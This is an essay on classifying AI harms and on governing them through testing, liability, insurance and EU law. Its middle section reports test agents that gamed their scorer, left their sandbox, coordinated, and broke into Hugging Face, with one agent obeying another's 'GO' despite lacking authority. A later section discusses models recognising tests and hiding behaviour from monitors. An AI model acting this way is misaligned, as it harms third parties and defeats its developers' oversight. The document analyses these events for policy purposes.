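| Failure of human oversight (unintentional) | People do not correct a system when they should | Software flagged 97 per cent of recordings from an English test as suspicious, reviewers declared more than half of these invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas |
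| Integration harm (unintentional) | A system works as intended but does not suit its setting | Starbucks used software to match shifts to expected trade, which left staff with unpredictable hours and pay |

AI failures were the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. Unintentional harm was more common than intentional harm, but this result depends partly on how Hoffmann handled doubtful cases. She treats intention as a spectrum that includes negligence and reckless disregard, much like the degrees of fault in criminal law. Because outsiders rarely know what a company expected, she assumed harm was unintentional unless evidence showed otherwise. Starbucks probably did not set out to make its staff's lives harder, but if its managers knew this would happen and went ahead to save money, a criminal lawyer might call it oblique intent.

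In another 48 incidents, somebody plainly meant harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether the developer had built a harmful system or a user had misused an ordinary one. These cases are easy to sort by whether anyone wanted the harm, but much harder to sort under Google DeepMind's definition of misuse, which depends on what the developer wanted. They make up 24 per cent of the sample, so this is a serious practical weakness in the definition. A regulator would also be unsure whether to pursue the developer or the user.

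None of the six mechanisms is called "structural". Integration harm seems closest to structural risk, since it can occur without a malicious actor or a fault. In Chicago, for example, a gunfire detection system sent police to about 70 alerts a day, and officers became slower to respond to emergency calls. But the city could have stopped using the system, just as Starbucks could have changed its software, so neither case meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural risk.

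A better example, listed under failures of human oversight, is NarxCare, a program that scores American patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Many states require doctors to consult it before prescribing certain drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. According to Hoffmann, doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores and prescribe less, even to patients who need the drugs. Replacing one doctor would not help, because the next would have the same reason to be cautious. The database can therefore include structural causes under another name.

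Hoffmann concludes that no single approach will prevent all six kinds of harm. Better security would not help a barista with an unpredictable income, and better software testing would not stop reviewers from trusting a machine too much. She also argues that harm so far has been only weakly related to how capable a system is, since many incidents involved simple, single-purpose programs. Rules that apply only above a certain level of computing power would miss these. Her examples are good evidence about past harm, but not about how much damage the most capable models could do. Nine months after she published, a very capable model caused an incident unlike any of them.

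### Generative AI and harm to bystanders

Malicious people play a larger part in incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 such incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection. Two researchers practised on a tenth of the cases, classified the rest separately and discussed every disagreement. They recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of people harmed and every contributing failure for each incident, so one incident can count in several categories.

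Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, about 40 per cent of the total. The next most common failures were problems with how developers collected or used data (86), use of AI that people had not been told about or did not want (80) and invented information (56). The most frequent harms were impersonation or identity theft (108) and political manipulation (95). Many of the malicious cases involved deepfakes, such as a fake recording of an executive that criminals used to defraud his company.

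An earlier study of 639 incidents by Velázquez and colleagues found that most harm was not malicious. It covered all kinds of AI, and Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to what is distinctive about generative AI. This is plausible, since a voice generator is more useful to a fraudster than a program that plans shifts. But the two teams also used different methods, as Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the reports. In any case, the balance between accidents and misuse depends on which systems people are using at the time, so a regulator should be wary of treating either as the main problem.

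Most of the 499 incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the AI system. Typical victims were the subject of a fake pornographic image or a magazine editor swamped with machine-written stories. Velázquez and colleagues had instead found that most incidents harmed the person using the system.

Companies have less incentive to prevent harm when the victims are not their customers. A careless car maker loses customers, but the victim of a deepfake was never the developer's customer and has no business to take elsewhere. Li and colleagues argue that developers therefore rarely have a reason to study these harms, and that outside bodies will probably have to reward or require such work. The immediate cause of these incidents is misuse, but developers' weak incentive to prevent it is a structural cause.

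Even an incident with no malicious user can have two necessary causes. Several people have presented courts with legal cases that a chatbot had invented. The invented cases did no harm in court until someone submitted them without checking. A Canadian lawyer who did this said she had not realised that ChatGPT could make things up. The incident was both an AI failure, as an engineer might call it, and professional carelessness, as a bar association might.

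The figures include some unproven harm, because the researchers assumed the worst when a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down. Nobody knew whether this was the right decision for the dog, but the researchers classified the incident as if it were wrong.

### Harm without a date

Only one of the 499 incidents involved job loss, and only one involved excessive energy use. This is weak evidence that generative AI has had little effect on either, because both databases define an incident as a single event. AIAAIC adds that the event must be sudden, and CSET's method also requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm. A cloned-voice fraud meets these conditions easily because it has a victim, a date and usually an identifiable kind of software, all of which a gradual fall in wages lacks.

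An invented example shows how much this can leave out. Suppose that 100,000 translators each earn £30,000 a year, and that competition from AI cuts their pay by 2 per cent a year for five years. Each would then earn:

£30,000 × 0.98⁵ = £27,118

The loss is £2,882 per translator, or about £288 million a year for the whole profession. It can't be tied to a particular day or to one company's software. The database would probably have no entry for it, though a single £20,000 fraud could have its own page.

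An arms race is even harder to record. Nothing visible may happen until a weapon fails or a crisis gets out of hand. Any report would then probably describe the failure or the crisis, and include the years of competition that made it likely only as background, if at all.

Both studies acknowledge these limits. Hoffmann excludes harms such as AI's energy use, students' overreliance on AI and the effect of AI companions on relationships, because they rarely appear as separate incidents. Li and colleagues warn that harm that builds up over months or years is unlikely to appear in their data. They also expect news coverage to favour sensational cases, while companies have little reason to publicise problems they find in their own products.

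Gaps in the databases do not show that structural harm is large either. The translators' pay might have fallen because of a recession, and news stories could not rule this out. An economist would have to compare their pay with that of similar workers less exposed to AI. Incident databases are useful for studying accidents and misuse but cannot show what share of all harm from AI is structural.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

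In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a long technical report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent review. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment for this but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication.

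The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks kept trying and found a way to leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

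The agents spent most of this effort on cheating. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But they had read a published description of the test and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each code. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of its source code. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how codes were obtained, so it would have accepted the ones the agents already had.

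### An accident with early warnings

The intrusion was an accident by Byrnes's test, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted it. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

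An investigator who treats the incident as an accident will look for what failed. Among other failures, OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards during training by cheating or by tampering with their surroundings, which taught the model to do more of both. Amodei and colleagues had described this problem, known as reward hacking, ten years earlier. The remedies include correcting the rewards, removing impossible tasks and isolating the agents more securely.

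The word "accident" leaves open how much OpenAI should have foreseen. In late May, a team there noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' activity took down an internal service, and staff then discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these new runs.

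Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board or understand its importance. If so, the relevant knowledge was spread among people who did not put it together, and it would be hard to show that any one of them was reckless. The company could still have been negligent, since a competent developer might be expected to pass on such warnings.

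Asking about intent in this way gives the investigator another set of problems to fix. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a test. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes might have ended the June run on the first day, though they would not make a model less inclined to cheat.

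### Misalignment or mistake

Classifying the intrusion under Google DeepMind's scheme requires deciding what the agents knew. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models might not have considered their behaviour cheating. If so, the intrusion could have been a mistake by agents that did not understand where their task ended.

METR's review a month later points to misalignment. In the transcripts, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they expected it to help the group cheat. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. This evidence is stronger than the earlier account because it comes from the agents' recorded reasoning. However, METR had too much material to read and relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often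 unreliable.

Some agents refused to take part, as OpenAI would have wanted, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. The agent that continued arguably made a mistake about who could give it orders, although it had already recognised that it lacked authority.

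The agents were also wrong about the scorer, and this mistake was central to the incident. If they had known that the scorer would accept their codes, most of them would have had little reason to attack anyone, and the break-in would not have happened. But there would still have been hundreds of successful cheats, and OpenAI would have had a false measure of its model's abilities.

An investigator who diagnoses misalignment will therefore concentrate on training and supervision. OpenAI says it is rewarding models for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely, and teaching them to distrust instructions from other agents. It also now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models during tests. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but METR did not assess how well the safeguards worked.

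### What a structural investigation would need

The intrusion was not a structural risk in the strict sense, because one company, OpenAI, could have prevented it by keeping the test switched off after 5 July. The structural perspective may still help explain why the company restarted the test so soon.

The problem seems to extend beyond OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR said that Anthropic had reported similar incidents, and METR itself had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Competition could be a common cause. Customers want agents that finish long and difficult jobs, and OpenAI deliberately trained the main model in this incident to be persistent. A company that paused to make its agents more willing to give up might lose business to competitors that did not.

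But the companies also train their models in similar ways, which could produce the same behaviour without any commercial pressure. Nobody has published the evidence needed to choose between these explanations. METR agreed with OpenAI to examine only the agents' behaviour during the incident, not how it arose in training or how well the company responded. An investigator would need to know what deadlines the testing staff had, what a delay would have cost and whether rivals had faced the same choice. If competition proved important, the remedy would have to apply to all the companies. OpenAI has since delayed its largest planned training run at what it calls significant cost, which its rivals did not have to bear.

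The agents' behaviour had a structure too. While it was active, one agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Removing it would probably have slowed the work but not ended it, because hundreds of other agents had difficult tasks, the same scorer to fool and a channel for helping one another. In this respect the coordinator resembled the anxious general in the nuclear crisis. The difference is that OpenAI controlled every agent and could change the conditions for all of them at once.

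### State hackers and the part played by autonomy

Deliberate attacks by states are much easier to classify. Hoffmann cites reports from Microsoft and OpenAI that hackers backed by North Korea, Iran, Russia and China used ChatGPT to help them deceive people in defence, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency. The hackers wanted to do harm, OpenAI did not want them to, and the model did what they asked. This is misuse under every definition discussed so far.

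In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which AI had a much larger role. Anthropic said that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state chose the targets, and that its model Claude then did most of the work of breaking in. Claude did so much without supervision that the campaign was closer to the Hugging Face intrusion than to a spy asking a chatbot to polish an email. The campaign was still misuse, because people decided whom to attack and why.

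Autonomy therefore changes how much harm a malicious person can do, but does not by itself change the class of risk. A few hackers can attack more organisations if they do not have to carry out every step themselves. The hackers are still the people to stop, and a developer can close their accounts or a government can charge them. No hackers directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Autonomy does make incidents harder to classify when an agent goes further than its user asked. Suppose a spy tells an agent to steal files from one company, and the agent breaks into a hospital's network on the way. The theft is misuse. The attack on the hospital is harder to classify, because the spy did not ask for it and may not have wanted the attention. Closing the spy's account would stop both, but another customer's agent might make a similar unrequested attack while doing a legitimate job.

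A victim may be unable to tell at first which category an incident belongs to. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had reported the matter to law enforcement and knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know who was responsible. It could shut the intruder out without knowing that. It learned that no criminal was involved only after OpenAI traced the attack to its own test four days later.

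## How misuse and accidents call for different rules

The difference between misuse and accidents matters a great deal for AI rules, because someone who wants to misuse a system searches for its weak point, while ordinary faults occur without anyone looking for one.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that a filter stops 99 per cent of harmful requests and that each try is independent. A criminal who tries 300 times will get past the filter at least once with a probability of:

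1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95.1 per cent

Suppose another system summarises medical letters and makes a harmful error in 1 per cent of them. It will harm about three of the first 300 patients. Both systems fail 1 per cent of the time, but the criminal needs only one success, which he may be able to repeat or sell.

Improving the systems also does less to stop the criminal than to prevent accidents. If both failure rates fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the medical system harms a tenth as many patients. The criminal's chance of success over 300 tries falls to 26 per cent, but he can raise it to 95 per cent again by trying 3,000 times.

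In practice, attempts are rarely independent. A criminal who keeps sending the same request may get the same refusal each time, while one who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 300 attempts. Either way, it helps to limit how often he can try. If the developer closes an account after five requests, his chance of success with that account is 4.9 per cent. He would need 60 accounts to make 300 attempts, so the limit works only if the developer can stop him from opening new ones under false names.

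### Rules against misuse

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the means to do harm, the harm reaches its victims by some route, and other people respond. Rules can break the chain at any of these points.

Access limits and identity checks apply before someone uses a model. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers check customers against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organisations under US export restrictions. Shah and colleagues would offer models with dangerous capabilities only to vetted users. To decide which models to restrict, they test whether a model without safeguards could help someone do severe harm.

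Monitoring catches some of the malicious users who pass the identity check. Software can score each request for likely harm or look for warning signs in the model's internal activity, and staff can read some of the output. Five hundred requests for emails that impersonate a bank are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single request for a persuasive email.

None of this helps if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Shah and colleagues therefore want few people to be able to access the weights on their own, with other staff working through secure interfaces. Removing the dangerous capability from the model would be better still, but they report that researchers have no reliable way to do this yet and that it may damage useful abilities too.

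Criminal penalties give people a reason not to attempt misuse. In the United States, breaking into a computer network can carry up to ten years in prison. Anderljung and Hazell point out that the law often punishes failed attempts too, so an incompetent assassin can be charged with attempted murder. Penalties depend on finding the culprit, which is one reason for developers to keep records of what each user requests. Penalties probably do little to deter hackers who work for a foreign state.

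The law can also push companies that can prevent misuse to do so. American cardholders can challenge any unauthorised charge above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. Likely targets, such as power companies, can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. These defences work even if the attacker's AI comes from a developer that doesn't check its users.

Many measures against misuse work best if outsiders don't know the details. Anderljung and Hazell compare them to speed cameras, which lose much of their effect once drivers know the cameras' locations. But safety rules for accidents usually benefit from publicity, because a warning about a faulty brake helps everyone who owns the same car.

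### The cost to legitimate users

Most restrictions on misuse also get in the way of people who mean no harm. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and estimate it by multiplying two ratios:

Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of the harm a measure prevents divided by the share of the benefit it destroys. (One sentence in the paper inverts this ratio, but the paper's equation uses it in this form.) The product of the two ratios is the harm prevented for each pound of benefit lost. A product above 1 favours the measure, before counting what it costs to run.

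One of their three cases is a drug discovery system that produced designs for possible chemical weapons. In 2021 two researchers reversed the part of the program that steered it away from toxic molecules. Running on a 2015 laptop, the program listed more than 40,000 toxins within hours and predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons.

In an invented example, scientists use such a system 10,000 times a year, with an average benefit of £1,000 per use, and two people a year misuse it, with an average expected harm of £10 million each. The harm totals £20 million and the benefit £10 million, so the Value Ratio is 2. If a filter on highly toxic results would prevent 90 per cent of the harm and block 3 per cent of the useful work, the Targetedness Ratio is 30. Multiplying the two ratios gives 60, because the filter would prevent £18 million of harm and block £300,000 worth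 of research.

The answer depends heavily on the expected harm of £10 million per misuse, which nobody could estimate with confidence. If the expected harm were only £100,000, the same filter would score 0.6 and cost more than it saved. The method is therefore more useful for showing which estimate matters than for settling disagreements about the danger.

Anderljung and Hazell usually prefer to act later in the chain, when it is clearer what a person is doing. A question about how to break into a network may come from a thief or the network's security staff, and a developer often cannot tell which. They favour early restrictions if later defences are weak, the harm is large and a precise measure is available. Toxins meet these conditions fairly well. A developer could run the model only on its own servers, filter the results, keep a log for the police and approve exceptions for scientists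 who work on antidotes.

But the two researchers had built their system from public data and software, so a determined person could build another. Anderljung and Hazell still think it is worth reducing the number of people who can do so. They add that checks by companies that make chemicals to order probably matter even more.

### Restricted cyber capabilities and open-weight models

Legitimate and harmful uses are harder to separate in computer security, because anyone who finds a flaw can repair it or exploit it. In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

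When OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the model's full cyber capabilities. Such restrictions could give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have equally powerful tools.

They may not have long. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in April 2026 that his company's model was "not a special model", and he expected open-source models from China to have the same capabilities within a year and a half.

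The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't check identities, monitor requests or close accounts, and users can remove the safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that people could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code. Because the developer can't recall the copies, its most important decision is whether to publish the weights at all.

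Withholding a model's weights is not always safer. Ramakrishnan argues that once many powerful models are available, publishing another may help attackers little and defenders more. He calls the effect of open models on the balance between attack and defence "very much an open empirical question". Partly for this reason, he opposes making developers pay for all misuse regardless of fault, since they would bear the cost of attacks but receive little of the benefit to defenders. If he is right, a restriction that makes sense while one company is ahead could do more harm than good two years later.

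### Rules against accidents

Testing is far more informative about accidents than about misuse, because ordinary faults do not adapt to the test. Suppose a developer tests a system on 300 cases drawn at random from its normal use and finds no errors. A system with a 1 per cent error rate would do this well only 4.9 per cent of the time, so the true rate is probably below 1 per cent.

A test for accidents is only as reliable as its choice of cases. A self-driving car that passes 300 tests in sunshine may still fail in snow. Standards can require every developer to test in both conditions and reach the same result before release. The standards can also be public, because publishing a test does not make ordinary faults harder to find.

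Staged release helps catch rarer faults. A system with an error rate of 0.1 per cent has a 74 per cent chance of passing 300 tests without an error. If the developer first lets it handle 10,000 real cases, about ten will go wrong, which may be enough to reveal the fault. Releasing it for a million cases at once would produce about 1,000 errors.

Incident reporting lets other people learn from those ten errors. Reporting also matters within companies, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face showed. An outside auditor can check whether a company's precautions work in practice. At Uber, an auditor could have discovered before the fatal crash that supervisors rarely watched the recordings of their operators.

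Companies have reasons to avoid documenting the risks they find. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that investigates a risk and records its findings may give future plaintiffs proof that it knew of the danger. That could expose it to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish or deter. He therefore thinks liability cannot replace rules that let a government or independent experts make sure developers look for risks. California and New York have passed statutes that require frontier developers to disclose some of their precautions.

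### What negligence law requires

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Under the law of negligence, the company has to pay for the resulting harm if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists usually say a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

Suppose that an AI system runs a large port and has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. The figures are invented. The expected loss is:

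0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

A better shutdown mechanism would cost $4 million a year and halve the chance of an accident, saving $5 million in expected losses. Because it would save more than it costs, a court could find a company negligent for not having it.

Now suppose the company has only $2 billion to lose. It cannot pay more than that, whatever the damage, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year. Under strict liability, where the company pays for any harm it causes, halving the chance saves it $1 million, so it will not spend $4 million on the mechanism. Under negligence, buying the mechanism could free it from liability altogether, but this would still save it only $2 million.

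Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could cause more harm than its assets would cover. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal advice, cites the economist Steven Shavell's argument that companies disregard any liability beyond their assets. Even a large company can be judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough.

Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability here. The port company would need at least $8 billion at stake to buy the mechanism under strict liability, but only $4 billion under negligence, because proper care would remove all of its liability instead of half. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason.

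He gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The table shows the expected costs, in millions of dollars, calculated from his figures. The cost to society is the cost of the precautions plus the expected damage.

| Precautions | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer under strict liability |
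|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic precautions. Under a negligence rule, it would choose the advanced ones if courts treated them as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million for precautions and owe no damages. Ramakrishnan's figures do not support his view that negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive precautions, at least if it cares only about money. Its expected loss never exceeds $100 million, so it would not spend $200 million to avoid liability. If courts required the comprehensive precautions, the developer would probably take only the basic ones.

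Negligence suits can also reveal how a company made its decisions. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him to, claims that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps. A trial could establish which account is right, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is sceptical of liability, points out that courts dismiss or parties settle the vast majority of such cases, so few produce findings that guide other companies.

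### Insurance and punitive damages

Compulsory insurance is one way to deal with companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. If the port company had to insure the full $10 billion, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $10 million a year, or $5 million with the better shutdown mechanism. The $5 million saving would make the $4 million mechanism worth buying.

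This works only if the insurer checks the mechanism and lowers the price. If it charges the same either way, the company has less reason to be careful because the insurer now bears the loss, a problem economists call "moral hazard". Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent harm outweigh moral hazard. Some insurers have audited their customers and paid for safety research, while others have set prices too low to win business or encouraged customers merely to tick boxes.

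Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, since customers give a company less reason to prevent those. He recommends a narrow insurance requirement for a few large developers, preferably met through a specialised insurer they own jointly. He would not let a developer use an insurer it owns alone. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he says it did not fund the research.

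An earlier paper by Trout, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), used nuclear power as a model and proposed that AI developers should be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit and have to insure against them. Weil objects to the limit because the public would bear any loss above it. He thinks a limit may suit nuclear power, where engineers know how to make a plant safe, but not AI, where nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

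Insurers may also refuse to cover a risk they cannot price. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes how uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left American vaccine makers and day-care providers, among others, unable to afford insurance or sometimes to get it at all. Weil would accept a similar outcome for the most dangerous AI systems. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself could not deploy the system. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if their own insurance costs rose by more than the extra safety was worth.

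Another proposal, published on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make frontier developers jointly responsible for damage that one of them could not pay for. Suppose five companies with $2 billion each had to cover a $10 billion loss at the port. The shutdown mechanism would save each company $1 million a year, or $5 million together. They would have a reason to watch the company that ran the port and to share the cost of the mechanism, though each would prefer the others to pay. Some disasters would still be too large for the developers to cover. The same article cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

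Weil's main answer is to charge companies for catastrophes that nearly happened. In his example, an AI system that runs a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer would then pay for a risk that no court could make it pay for after the catastrophe.

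American courts do not currently award damages this way. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer paper, Weil acknowledges that punitive damages require malice or recklessness and that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. The award in his example is also 200 times the compensation, and judges are wary of high multiples. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that such awards might be unconstitutional and would give developers only a vague idea of what to do differently. It prefers a government insurance scheme with prices based on risk, if anyone can set those prices accurately.

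Near misses are also not certain to happen. If only one deployment in ten led to a lawsuit like this one, a developer would pay $200 million on average for a $2 billion risk, unless courts multiplied the award by ten. Weil concedes that his plan would work poorly if catastrophes came without warning. He also accepts that no court could plausibly hold a company liable for publishing a model that led its rivals to rush and take less care.

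### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union already makes companies strictly liable for defective products and is about to apply the same rule to software, including AI. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Some law firms give 9 December, the date in the text before a correction in May.

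A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. In the earlier example of heating software that shuts down on the coldest night, the tenants' families would not need to show what the developer knew. Even a developer that had tested thoroughly would escape liability only if it could prove one of a few defences, such as that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge.

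The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. If the families had a plausible claim, a court could order the developer to disclose evidence, and would presume a defect if the developer refused. The court would also presume a defect if the software broke mandatory safety rules or had obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology was so complex that proof was excessively difficult, the families could succeed by showing that a defect was likely. The developer could try to rebut any of these presumptions.

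Some misuse falls under the same rules as accidents. If poor security makes the heating software defective and a hacker uses the flaw to shut down the boilers, the hacker's role does not reduce what the developer owes the tenants. A developer that still controls the software can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Hugging Face could not have used it to claim for its stolen source code. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product may be liable, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

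The Directive also does not solve the problem of companies that cannot pay damages. Member states may set up schemes to compensate victims of insolvent companies, but these schemes give the companies no additional reason to be careful.

Each country has to put the Directive into its own law. As of June 2026, only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, so the two regimes will operate side by side for a time, as Eversheds Sutherland (2026) notes in *Same Rules; Different Routes*. Jones Day adds that a substantial update may bring an older product under the new rules, which could matter a great deal for AI systems that change often. In October 2026, the United Kingdom's Law Commission proposed treating software as a product too, but this is not yet law.

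The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) linked the renewed debate to recent incidents with AI agents, which raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale.

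### Systems that recognise a test

Tests of an ordinary system are useful because it behaves much the same whether or not anyone is testing it. A misaligned system may behave differently during tests, and Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Suppose a system would do harm in 1 per cent of real cases, but recognises when it is being tested nine times out of ten and behaves well in those tests. Only about 30 of 300 tests could then reveal the problem, and the system would have a 74 per cent chance of passing them all. The developer would need about 3,000 tests to get the confidence that 300 would give for a system that cannot recognise tests. If the system recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem.

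Other accident rules become less reliable. A system might behave well during a staged release until its developer relaxed supervision, or it might conceal incidents that people were supposed to report. Publishing a standard could help the system as it would help a fraudster, and OpenAI's agents did use a published description of their test.

Developers can borrow access limits and monitoring from the rules against misuse, and keep some of their tests secret. But identity checks are no use against a system that the developer built itself, and the threat of prison may not deter it. Correcting the behaviour that monitoring reveals also carries a risk that repairing a faulty brake does not. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers train a system to avoid setting off the monitor, it may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

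A developer would still be liable for what its system did, but it is less clear what negligence law could require if nobody knew how to prevent the harm. Weil argues that victims would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer had failed to take, and that under current law, declining to build or deploy the system does not count as one. This is one of his main reasons for preferring strict liability, which would also reward developers for inventing new precautions, whereas negligence generally requires only established ones.

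Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous system can itself be negligent. A Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case, the judge Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He also wants courts to let a jury infer negligence when a model does something that would clearly be a serious wrong if a person did it.

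These precedents show that courts could reach such a decision, but lawsuits over general-purpose AI models are too recent to show whether courts will. The same question could arise under the Product Liability Directive, where a developer might argue that no known test could have revealed a defect that its system concealed. If a court accepted this defence, victims could lose their claim under the Directive even if the developer had released the system knowing that its tests were unreliable.

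## How structural risks could be governed

A lawsuit needs a defendant, and many structural harms have none. If one of the translators whose pay fell by 2 per cent a year sued a company that sells translation software, the company could truthfully reply that her pay would have fallen anyway because its rivals sold similar software, and each rival could say the same. None of them has obviously done anything wrong, since offering cheaper translations is lawful.

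Restraint by one company may also achieve little. Suppose, in another invented example, that AI companies do 100 units of some kind of risky work a year, and that a company responsible for 30 of them stops. If four-fifths of its customers move to equally careless rivals, 24 units come back and the total is 94 instead of 70. If the rivals instead run 25 per cent more risk on each unit, those 24 units carry as much risk as the 30 the company gave up, so the total risk does not fall. This is why the penalty in the earlier example of two competing firms had to apply to both.

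### Four conditions for collective rules

Zwetsloot and Dafoe named four things that norms and institutions need if they are to change many actors' behaviour at once:

- a sufficiently common definition of the problem
- agreement on where to draw the lines
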